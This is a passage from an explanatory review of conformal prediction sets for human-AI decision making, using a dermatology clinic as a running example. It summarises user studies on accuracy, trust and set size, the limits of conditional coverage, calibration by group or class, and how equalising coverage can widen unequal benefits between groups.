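This needs no assumption about the order of patients or her behaviour. After 1,000 cases in which her list contained the truth, the loss rate is guaranteed to be within about 1.1 percentage points of the target. In simulations where the human sets grew from two labels to three, or the photographs became less distorted, the online version stayed near its targets while fixed thresholds drifted away from theirs. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so the loss rate can still exceed the target in some months if it is lower in others.

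### Several rounds of exchange

The dermatologist may also want to discuss a case with the model before deciding. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such conversations. In each round, the human gives a set and a message, and the model replies with its own set and message. The human decides when to stop.

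Calibration in advance then fails within a single case, because the set the model shows in the first round affects the human's set in the second. The thresholds therefore affect the data needed to choose them. If a clinic recorded conversations under one pair of thresholds and used them to compute a better pair, the dermatologist would respond differently to the new sets, and the recordings would no longer represent her responses. For this reason, Noorani and colleagues use only online adjustment.

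Harm is also harder to define when she changes her mind between rounds. Suppose she lists melanoma in the first round and drops it in the second. The user has to specify a rule for when the model must keep a true answer. The rule could apply when her latest set contains the answer, when her last two sets do, or when she has proposed it at least once. A second rule specifies when the model must supply a true answer that she lacks. A case counts as a failure if, in any round, either rule applies and the model's set omits the true answer.

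The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation and change only after the true answer is known. With a step size of 0.1, the failure rate after 1,000 cases exceeds its target by at most 1.1 percentage points. After 20 cases the bound is 55 points, so the guarantee is of little use at first.

The average also includes cases where no rule applied, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for a single round. If the dermatologist's final list omits the correct diagnosis in 20% of cases, the model could miss it in all of those cases and still meet a failure target of 0.20 for the second rule. A clinic would need to set the target well below her miss rate.

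The researchers first tested the method with two language models. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew a patient's demographics and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played the assistant, which had further clinical evidence. The simulated physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the harm target was looser, and recovered more of the diagnoses it had missed when the target for the second rule was stricter. However, its instructions described the assistant's suggestions as informed and told it not to repeat its previous answer stubbornly, so its willingness to follow the sets came partly from the instructions.

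In the second test, fifty real people completed 1,000 trials in which they saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated the number of triangles, squares or stars as a range of three whole numbers. An AI assistant that had received a degraded copy of the picture then showed them its own set of counts. Participants saw the picture again for half a second, revised their range, received a second set and gave a final range. They could ignore the assistant throughout.

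The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions with different failure targets. With the 5% harm target, participants whose first range contained the true count dropped that count in 5.1% of trials when the assistant's set included it and in 35.3% when the set left it out. With the 30% harm target, participants whose first range missed the true count recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant's set included it and in 6.4% when the set left it out.

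These gaps may exaggerate the influence of the sets, because the pictures the assistant failed on were probably harder for people too. Comparing the randomly assigned versions avoids that problem, and the effects were in the same direction. Participants abandoned more correct answers under the looser harm target and recovered more missed ones under the stricter recovery target. No group worked without the assistant, so the study can't show whether people would have done better alone.

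## What experiments found when people could ignore the set

Under free choice, the set is only advice, and a clinic cannot predict from its coverage what the dermatologist will do with it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared free choice only with restriction, but three other studies compared sets with other kinds of advice. One found that people were no more accurate with sets than with a single suggested answer, another found gains mainly on damaged photographs, and the third found gains on all of its tasks. The participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph.

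### Higher ratings, same accuracy

In their first study, Babbar and colleagues asked 30 people to name the subjects of 18 small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Half saw the classifier's most probable label beside each photograph, and the other half saw a RAPS set with an error rate of 0.1. For a photograph of a pear, the first group read that the top prediction was "orange", while the second read that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was orange or pear. After each answer, participants rated their confidence and the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 10. At the end, they rated their trust in the model.

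| Measure | Single label | Set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

People trusted the sets more and found them more useful, but they did not name more photographs correctly. On the hardest third of the photographs, people rated usefulness at 7.28 with sets and 5.30 without, while accuracy was 66% with sets and 64% without. On the easiest third, people with sets were more confident (8.82 against 7.88), although their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower (87% against 90%). A clinic that only asked its dermatologists whether they liked the sets could wrongly conclude that the sets were improving their diagnoses.

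Babbar and colleagues' table shows no improvement in accuracy from sets over the top label alone, and in their summary of the study they report no significant difference. They write in the abstract that sets improve "human-AI team performance", which is true of this study only if performance includes trust and perceived usefulness.

The study is also too small to show that sets don't help. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 7 points in either direction.

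The researchers hand-picked six photographs from each of three levels of difficulty, including two at each level with a wrong top label but a set containing the right one. The top label was therefore right on two thirds of the photographs, close to the classifier's usual 65%. The sets had a stated 90% chance of containing the answer but, judging by the appendix's description of the selection, they always contained it. Users of a real system would see a set without the answer in about one case in ten, and might come to trust the sets less.

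This selection should have favoured the sets, since in a third of the cases they contained the right answer and the other group did not see it. Accuracy was still equal, perhaps partly because people can often see when a single label is wrong. Those who saw only the top label were right 76% of the time, more often than the label itself, so they must sometimes have corrected it.

Every group in this study received advice. In a separate check, 20 people classified 15 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 photographs unaided and were right 69% of the time. Those photographs differed from the ones in the main study, so comparing the results does not show whether either display helped.

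### Familiar and corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a much larger experiment. They recruited 600 people, analysed the answers of 599, and used photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Each person labelled 16 photographs with one of four displays:

- no prediction;
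- the classifier's top label with its probability;
- the top ten labels with their probabilities;
- a RAPS set with 95% target coverage, sorted from most to least probable but without probabilities.

Participants could choose any of the thousand labels, including ones the display didn't suggest, and could use a search tool to find the one they wanted. They earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct answer.

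Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary, like those used for calibration. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with severe blur, snow or frost. The classifier had not been calibrated on such photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to them.

| | Familiar photographs | Corrupted photographs | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without predictions | 53% | 38% | 41% |
| Classifier alone | 73% | 52% | about 57% |
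| People with the top label | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| People with the top ten | 76% | 59% | 64% |
| People with the set | 73% | 63% | 66% |

All three kinds of advice helped a great deal. But on familiar photographs, people with sets did no better than the classifier alone or people who saw only its top label. On corrupted photographs, people with sets did four percentage points better than people with either of the other displays.

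These averages combine very different results. Zhang and colleagues sorted the photographs by how difficult they were for the classifier and by the size of their sets. On difficult familiar photographs with sets averaging 8 labels, people were right 74% of the time with sets, 65% with the top ten labels and 56% with the top label, although the margins of error overlapped. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, people with sets were right only 53% of the time.

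On corrupted photographs that were still easy for the classifier, people were less accurate with sets (80%) than with the top ten labels (86%) or the top label (90%). All three displays contained the right label for every one of these photographs, so the lower accuracy with sets came only from people choosing a different label. The researchers suggest that the probabilities on the other displays may have made the right label easier to find.

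The advantage of sets came from corrupted photographs that were difficult for the classifier. For these photographs, the table shows how often each display contained the right label and how often people gave that label.

| Display | Right label shown, smaller sets (mean 30) | People right | Right label shown, larger sets (mean 91) | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | – | 52% |
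| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The sets nearly doubled people's accuracy where they did badly alone. Where people were already right 52% of the time, sets of about 91 labels made no difference, and showing the top ten labels instead cut accuracy to 30%. Most of those ten labels were wrong, and many participants evidently did not ignore them, so letting people ignore bad advice does not ensure that it is harmless.

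This comparison can't show that conformal calibration caused the advantage. The sets contained the right label far more often than the top ten did, but they were also three to nine times as long. A fixed list of the top 30 or top 90 labels might have helped just as much.

The sets contained the right answer for 95% of the photographs that participants saw, but for an average of only about 80% of all the photographs that the researchers corrupted in these ways. People using the same system on randomly chosen corrupted photographs would therefore see more sets without the right answer.

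### How people used the displays

In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 81% of participants who were shown predictions said they had consulted them, and at most 3% in any group said they had relied entirely on their own judgement. Of those shown sets, 39% said they looked at the suggestions first and then checked them, compared with 17% of those shown the top label. People shown only the top label were the most likely to explore the tree of categories for a better answer (60%, against 28% of those shown sets).

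On familiar photographs, 90% of participants shown prediction sets took every answer from the display, compared with 95% of those shown the top ten labels and 39% of those shown only the top label. On corrupted photographs, the shares fell to 48%, 25% and 3%. People seem to search within a longer list but look elsewhere when a single label looks wrong.

When people with sets mislabelled a familiar photograph, the set had contained the right label 60% of the time. Half of the 26 people who said they trusted the sets concentrated on the first few suggestions, although the coverage guarantee applies only to the whole set. A dermatologist who reads only the first two of four listed diagnoses likewise loses part of the coverage the clinic calibrated for.

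Even wrong answers were sometimes closer to the true label when people had a set. The researchers measured this by counting the steps between the chosen label and the true one in the tree of categories. On difficult, familiar photographs with smaller sets, answers were on average about 1.5 steps away with sets, 1.8 with either of the other aids and 2.4 with no aid. This helps if a near miss does less harm than an answer that is far off, as may be the case when two diagnoses call for the same treatment.

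Participants did not value the sets more highly than the other displays, unlike participants in the study by Babbar and colleagues. When asked what they would pay to use their display in another round, people offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top label. Each display had raised earnings by only $0.86 to $0.98 compared with working alone, so people overestimated the value of all three.

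### A trial with matched coverage

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial designed to separate the effect of seeing several answers from the effect of seeing a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The trial randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to either no aid, the model's top three labels or a RAPS set, with 50 people in each combination.

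To match coverage, the researchers measured how often the top three labels missed the right answer on the calibration cases and used that rate as α for the conformal sets. Both groups saw the resulting coverage on screen, for example a 92% probability that the answer was one of those listed. Neither group saw probabilities for individual labels or the model's ranking. Participants first practised on 20 cases. They could give any answer and learned the correct one after every response.

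In the first task, people named an object after seeing its photograph for 0.22 seconds. In the second, they chose the emotion that best fitted an online comment. In the third, they decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team.

The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' accuracy. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

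| Task | Possible labels | Mean set size | Top three against no aid | Sets against no aid | Sets against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On every task, people were more accurate with sets than with no aid or with the top three labels, and all six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with the top three. The effect size for sets over no aid was 1.0, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which implies that people without aid were right roughly half the time. Coverage was not perfectly matched, which put the sets at a disadvantage on this task. On new comments, they contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the top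 three.

The researchers had registered a plan to use a collection of Twitter posts, but they replaced it with the Wikipedia sentences because many of the posts were not in English. They also used a simpler statistical test than planned. Neither change seems likely to explain an effect that appeared on all three tasks.

### Where the gain came from

Sets helped most when they contained a single label. The top-three display always adds two wrong answers, even when the model is nearly certain, while a conformal set can leave them out. People without aid also did worse on the cases that received larger sets, so the same cases tended to be hard for both humans and models. The dermatologist could therefore use the size of a set to decide where to spend her time.

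To test the effect of set size, Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and a less well tuned version of RAPS. The average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate in both versions when the sets were the same size, but overall accuracy fell because the second version produced fewer single-label sets. The result fits the main findings but is weak evidence by itself, since the 2.2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8.

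Another follow-up used a weaker model on the object task, one that was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. People shown conformal sets were much more accurate with the better model, while people shown the top three labels gained less from it. Conformal sets get shorter as the model improves, but a top-three list always has three labels.

People chose from the sets about as often as the stated coverage would suggest.

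| Task | Stated coverage | Chose from the top three | Chose from the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may help people tell when to trust them. These figures can't establish that, because someone could choose answers outside the set in exactly 8% of cases and still do so in the wrong cases. A top-three list is also usually longer than a conformal set, so it is more likely to include an answer that a person reached independently.

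In the emotion task, most errors came from people choosing the wrong emotion from a set that contained the right one. People answered wrongly in about 41% of cases. They answered outside the set in only 8%, and the set lacked the right emotion in at most another 8%, so this kind of error occurred in at least a quarter of all cases. Requiring people to answer from the set could not have prevented those errors.

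### Time, and the model on its own

The sets did not consistently save time. People with sets were the fastest group on the object and name tasks, but on the emotion task people without aid were faster. The difference was clear only on the name task, with an effect size of 0.9 against both other groups. Single-label sets saved the most time. Zhang and colleagues found that people with sets or the top ten took slightly longer than the others, in sessions that averaged about 20 minutes for 16 photographs. A short list may reduce searching, but it also takes time to read, so whether it saves time overall depends on the task.

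In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with sets. On the name task, it was right 91.1% of the time. People with sets did better than the model only on the object task, where people without aid also beat it.

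An organisation that cared only about accuracy would therefore have done better on those two tasks by removing the human. The sets improved human decisions, but people's final answers were still less accurate than the model's top answers. The results may have differed on the object task because the emotion and name models had trained on examples from the same collections as the test cases, while the object model had not. The emotion model could learn the habits of the people who had labelled the comments, and their labels may be the only standard of correctness for emotions. The models are also several years old, and people would probably be less able to improve on current ones.

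On the object task, people and the model could complement each other, but this depended on the category. The model was weak on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people tended to recognise these less accurately with its sets than alone. On backpacks, books and candles, where the model was stronger than people, people using its sets were sometimes more accurate than either alone. A clinic could find the same pattern if its classifier were good at melanoma but poor at a rare cancer that the dermatologist usually recognises.

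### Why the studies disagree

The three studies compared sets with different alternatives and under different conditions.

| | Babbar and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Cresswell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10 or 20 |
| Sets compared with | Top label | No aid, top label, top ten | No aid, top three |
| Typical set size | A few labels | About 3 to 91 by group | 1.7 to 2.5 on average |
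| Probabilities of labels | None | For top label and top ten only | None |
| Feedback during the task | None reported | Running total of earnings | Correct answer every time |
| Choice of cases | By hand | Balanced by difficulty and set size | Random |

Much of the disagreement over familiar photographs probably arises because only one of the experiments showed probabilities with its top labels. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the top-three list looked the same whether the model's confidence was high or low, so only the conformal set revealed uncertainty. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a person with the top-ten list could see that the first label had a probability of, say, 0.95 and stop reading. The sets didn't show these probabilities and had little to add to the list. If this explanation is right, people benefit from knowing how confident the model is, and a set is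 only one way to show them.

Sets help most when they contain one label, as many do when there are 10 or 20 possible labels and the model is good. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, more than half of the sets also had at most one label. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of easy and difficult photographs and of larger and smaller sets, so participants saw far fewer single-label sets than users would on ordinary photographs. This design was good for studying large sets, but it made the average result for familiar photographs look less favourable to sets than it might be in practice.

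Feedback may have helped people learn how to use the sets. Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues could find out within a few dozen cases that a single-label set was nearly always right. A dermatologist gets feedback later and less often, so she would learn more slowly. None of the studies varied the feedback, so we can only guess at its effect.

The small sample alone could explain why Babbar and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. If sets had the same advantage over a single label as they had over the top three labels on the emotion task, a study with 15 people per group would have about a one in five chance of detecting it.

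### Evidence from specialists

Far less evidence comes from trained professionals. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 cardiologists who read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Those given a set of possible answers were significantly more accurate than those given a single suggested answer. The effect size was 0.53 in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation relevant to the case improved accuracy further, with an effect size of 0.62.

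This is the most encouraging result for clinical use because it involves doctors and a task with overlapping diagnoses. But it comes from a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which researchers stage the output of a system that participants believe is working, so it tests the format of the advice more than the performance of a deployed conformal system. Both groups also received advice, so the difference between them does not show how either would compare with unaided cardiologists or with a model alone.

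Other medical work has compared sets with experts' opinions without testing whether the sets improve decisions. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes a system for classifying images of skin tissue. In 56 cases where pathologists had split three to two, the system's sets contained most consensus labels and 64.3% of the minority's labels. The abstract calls for real-world deployments to find out how such sets affect pathologists' work.

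*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts chose for the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes. A specialist can dismiss an implausible label more easily than a member of the public can, but she may stop reading the sets if she sees many such labels.

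### What a sound test needs

A clinic testing whether lists help its dermatologists should include a group that works without them. On the difficult corrupted photographs with the largest sets, people were right 51% of the time with sets, 30% with the top ten, and 52% with no list. The sets therefore added nothing and the top ten lowered accuracy, but without the unaided group the sets would have appeared to give a large benefit.

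The clinic also needs to score the model's top answer on the same cases. Otherwise it could adopt the lists because they raised human accuracy from 50% to 59%, without noticing that the model alone would have reached 67%. It may still want a doctor to decide, but it should know how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

Another group should see probabilities that the clinic has checked against past cases. Hullman and colleagues note that it remains unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty. None of the three studies settles this. Zhang and colleagues showed people the classifier's own probabilities, which were unreliable on corrupted photographs, and they suggest testing corrected probabilities. A further group could see the set with a probability beside each diagnosis, to separate the effects of the list from those of the numbers.

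The cases should be a random sample of those the clinic expects to see. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar and colleagues broke the exchangeability on which coverage depends by choosing photographs by hand. Selection can also change how people compare with the model. The classifier used by Zhang and colleagues was right on 82% of ordinary photographs but only 73% of the familiar ones in the experiment, because half of those were chosen to be difficult. People with its advice equalled it on these photographs. They would probably have fallen behind on a typical mixture, which has more easy photographs, because they tended to do worse than the classifier on easy ones. A clinic that wants to study rare or difficult cases can include extra ones, provided it gives them less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

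The clinic should report time per case alongside accuracy, and do so separately for each set size, because single-label sets may save time that longer sets use up. The measured time should include any spent searching for an answer outside the list. Participants in online studies have a financial reason to hurry, since most of their pay is fixed, so their times may be a poor guide to how long a doctor would take with a patient in the room.

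Such a test needs more people than most clinics employ. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage that sets had over the top three on the emotion task would require about 90 participants per group. Having each dermatologist read some photographs with lists and others without would reduce that number, because comparing each doctor's results with her own makes differences in skill between doctors matter less. Keeping every answer and the list shown with it also lets later researchers use the data to study new questions. Giacchetta and colleagues studied when to show a set and when to withhold it by reusing the answers that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had collected under free choice, without running another trial.

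## Where coverage fails for single cases, groups and new data

A clinic can check its lists on a random sample of patients, find the true diagnosis in 90% of them, and still be failing one kind of patient almost every time. Suppose nine tenths of its patients have common conditions, and the lists contain the true diagnosis for 98% of them. The other tenth have rare conditions, and the lists contain the true diagnosis for only 18% of them. Average coverage is then

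0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%

so the lists meet their target. Conformal calibration guarantees only this average over all cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Coverage that holds within a group, or for one particular case, is conditional coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a similar example for skin images. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients still averages just over 90%.

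### Why the 90% does not apply to one patient

The 90% figure is the chance that the prediction set contains the correct diagnosis for a patient drawn at random, before anyone has looked at the photograph. Once the dermatologist has seen the photograph and knows the patient's age and history, the chance for this patient may be quite different. She might still tell the patient that she is 90% sure the patch is a melanoma or a mole. In the example above, that figure would be too low for a patient with a common condition and far too high for one with a rare condition.

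Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who uses a method with 95% coverage to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients. The 95% is an average over all patients, so it would be little comfort to a young patient.

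Published work sometimes blurs the distinction between coverage on average and coverage for each case. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, correctly describe the guarantee for skin lesions as marginal, but add that the method gives "a confidence bound for each patient". They show how set size varies with patients' age and sex, but not how coverage varies. Some of their prediction sets also show a percentage beside each diagnosis, which appears to be the classifier's score. Conformal calibration does not correct these scores.

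### Why no method can guarantee it for every patient

No method can give every patient a useful 90% guarantee without assuming something about how photographs relate to diagnoses. No two photographs are identical, so no patient in the calibration set has the same photograph as a new patient. Without an assumption, nothing rules out that everyone with the new patient's exact photograph has carcinoma, even if all the patients with similar photographs had moles. The method would therefore have to list carcinoma at least 90% of the time. The same is true of the other three diagnoses, so the lists would contain at least 3.6 of the four diagnoses on average, no better than lists from a classifier whose scores are pure noise.

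Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. When the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the intervals must be infinitely long on average.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold in every group above a certain size, however the group is picked. If the clinic wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, it could aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within one tenth of the patients, coverage there would still be 90%. The lists would be very long, but the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better. The clinic therefore has to choose in advance which groups to protect, or assume that patients with similar photographs have similar chances of each diagnosis.

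### Calibrating by group, by class or by a chosen feature

A clinic can guarantee coverage for specific groups by dividing its calibration photographs by group and computing a separate threshold for each, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. If the clinic groups patients by skin type, at least 90% of the patients of each type will get a list that includes the true diagnosis, on average over calibration sets.

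It can do the same by class, with one threshold for each diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues show why this may be necessary. They built APS lists for a collection of skin images with seven conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma, whereas a clinic would want higher coverage for those six than for moles.

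Suppose the calibration photographs of moles give a threshold of 0.60, and those of melanomas give 0.92. A mole is then listed if its probability is at least 0.40, and a melanoma if its probability is at least 0.08. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.85 for a mole and 0.10 for melanoma, the separate thresholds list both, whereas the single cut-off of 0.15 from the earlier example would list only the mole.

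However, each group or class needs its own calibration cases. If a skin type accounts for 5% of 1,000 calibration photographs, its threshold rests on 50 cases, and its long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Dividing the photographs by skin type, sex and diagnosis at once would leave many groups with almost none. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a clinic able to collect enough extra images for every group might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

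A clinic can also calibrate by a feature that predicts where the lists will fail. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) found that ordinary conformal sets tend to miss the true label when the classifier is confident and wrong. Nobody knows at the time whether the classifier is wrong, so the paper uses a "trust score" as a clue. This score is the new image's distance from the nearest training image of any other class, divided by its distance from the nearest training image of the predicted class. A low score means that the image resembles some other class more closely. The threshold varies with both the classifier's confidence and the trust score.

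On ImageNet, this reduced the average gap between actual and target coverage, across groups of images with similar confidence and trust scores, from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points. But the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. On a collection of place photographs with many rare classes, however, the gap fell from 5.6 points to 1.7 and the sets became smaller.

Kaur and colleagues also tested the method on clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. The lowest coverage for any skin type rose from 86% to 87%, although the method had no information about skin type. The gain is about as large as its standard error, and the average list grew from 27 conditions to 30. Calibrating separately for each skin type left the lowest coverage at 86%.

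### Coverage at each set size

Dermatologists see the length of each list and will probably trust short ones more, so the clinic should measure coverage separately for each length. Mehrtens and colleagues use a two-answer test to show how misleading average coverage can be. Both systems in the table have 90% coverage.

| Output | Patients, system A | Patients, system B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 80% | 0% |
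| One answer, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |

Eight out of nine single-label answers are correct in system A, but none are correct in system B. Real classifiers seldom behave as badly as system B, and single-label sets in the skin-image experiment had coverage above the target. This happened because the classifier's confidence was informative, which conformal calibration does not ensure. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore object to studies that keep only the single-label sets and treat them as reliably accurate.

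A common summary is size-stratified coverage, the lowest coverage found at any set size. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, APS sets from one network had 94% coverage overall at a 95% target, but 88% at the worst size. For LAC, the simplest score, the lowest coverage was zero with all three networks at an 80% target, because some sets were empty. A clinic should also report the number of cases at each size, since low coverage among a dozen patients may be due to chance.

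### Many classes, most of them rare

Class-wise calibration becomes impractical when there are hundreds of classes and most have few examples. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* studies this problem with Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which a few of the 1,081 species account for most of the images. The table compares three methods with a 90% target for overall coverage.

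| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, with scores adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |

With a single threshold, the lists are short but usually leave out the right answer for 421 species. With separate thresholds, any species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has an infinite threshold, so it appears on every list, and a list of 780 species is too long to help a user identify a flower.

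The third method changes the score by dividing the probability of each species by that species' share of the training photographs. Suppose a common species has a probability of 0.50 and makes up 5% of the photographs, while a rare one has a probability of 0.05 and makes up 0.1%. Their ratios are 10 and 50, so the rare species joins the list first. If the probabilities are correct, a cut-off on this ratio gives the highest possible average coverage across species, counting each species equally, for a given average set size. The method still guarantees overall coverage.

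A user can also multiply the ratio by a weight for classes that matter more. When the researchers gave extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction, coverage of those species rose, the lists grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A clinic could give melanoma extra weight in the same way.

Their other method, INTERP-Q, uses a weighted average of each species' own threshold and the common one. Putting 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, instead of all of it, cuts the average list from 780 species to 7.6. Suppose the common threshold is 0.60 and a rare species' own threshold is 1, the maximum score, which the method substitutes for infinity. The weighted average is 0.996, so the species needs a probability of at least 0.004 to be listed. The classifier gives most rare species less than that on most photographs, so they are left off the list.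 The guaranteed overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, although the actual coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

The best method depends on the user. The researchers tested all three kinds of list on a simulated "expert verifier", a simulated "random guesser", and mixtures of the two. Separate thresholds suit the verifier, who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, but are useless to the guesser, who has a 1 in 780 chance of picking it from a list of 780 species. The rarity-adjusted lists worked well for both. Compared with the single unadjusted threshold, they raised accuracy for the worst-served species and lowered it only slightly for the best-served. Neither simulated user gets tired, so even the verifier's results make long lists look more useful than they would be to a real botanist.

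### When equal coverage made outcomes less equal

In 2020, Yaniv Romano and three co-authors proposed equal coverage for all protected groups as a standard of fairness, and many researchers adopted it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sets that meet this standard help people equally with cases from different groups.

The researchers ran preregistered trials with 600 people on three tasks. In the first, participants saw a photograph of someone for one second and chose that person's occupation from a list of 20. In the second, they matched a short biography to one of ten occupations. In the third, they identified which of eight emotions an actor was expressing in a recording. The researchers grouped the people in the material, not the participants, using apparent age for the photographs and gender for the biographies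 and recordings.

For each task, 50 people worked without aid and 150 used prediction sets with about 90% coverage, 50 for each of three kinds. The first kind was ordinary conformal sets. The second used a separate threshold for each group to equalise coverage. The third used a single probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average set size, and had no conformal guarantee. Participants could choose any answer and saw the correct one after each response. Each participant gave 50 scored answers.

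The next table shows how much the two conformal versions helped. An odds ratio of 1.34 means the odds of a correct answer were 34% higher than without aid, which would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57%. A value below 1 means people did worse with the sets.

| Task | Group | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
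| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Female | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Male | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings | Female | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings | Male | 1.36 | 1.12 |

On every task, equalising coverage widened the gap in accuracy gains between the groups that benefited most and least. On the photographs, this gap rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

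The researchers think this happens because people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage. If a classifier is less accurate on photographs of older people, using one threshold for everyone gives older people lower coverage. Raising their coverage to 90% requires a higher threshold and therefore larger sets. Younger people's coverage comes down to 90%, so their sets become smaller and more of those sets contain a single label. Small sets help people most, so the group that the classifier already served well gains further. The last column of the table below shows the odds ratio for the group that benefited most divided by the odds ratio for the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit.

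| Task | Kind of set | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
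| Recordings | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

Most of the table fits this explanation, but the result for biographies with lists of a fixed average size does not. Men and women had lists of almost identical length in that case, yet the benefits were as unequal as with equal coverage. The ratios are also descriptive, with no test of whether they exceed what chance would produce, and the two values of 0.91 are not significantly different from 1. The evidence for the general pattern is that equal coverage did worse than ordinary sets on all three tasks.

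Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes, or an equal share of single-label sets, in each group. They infer this from the pattern across conditions, since none of their sets was designed to equalise size between groups. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explored the idea using language models in place of human participants. As in the human trials, equal coverage was less fair than ordinary sets on all three tasks, but the sizes of the differences did not match. On the recordings, for example, the best-served group's advantage under equal coverage was 28% with people and 79% with the language model.

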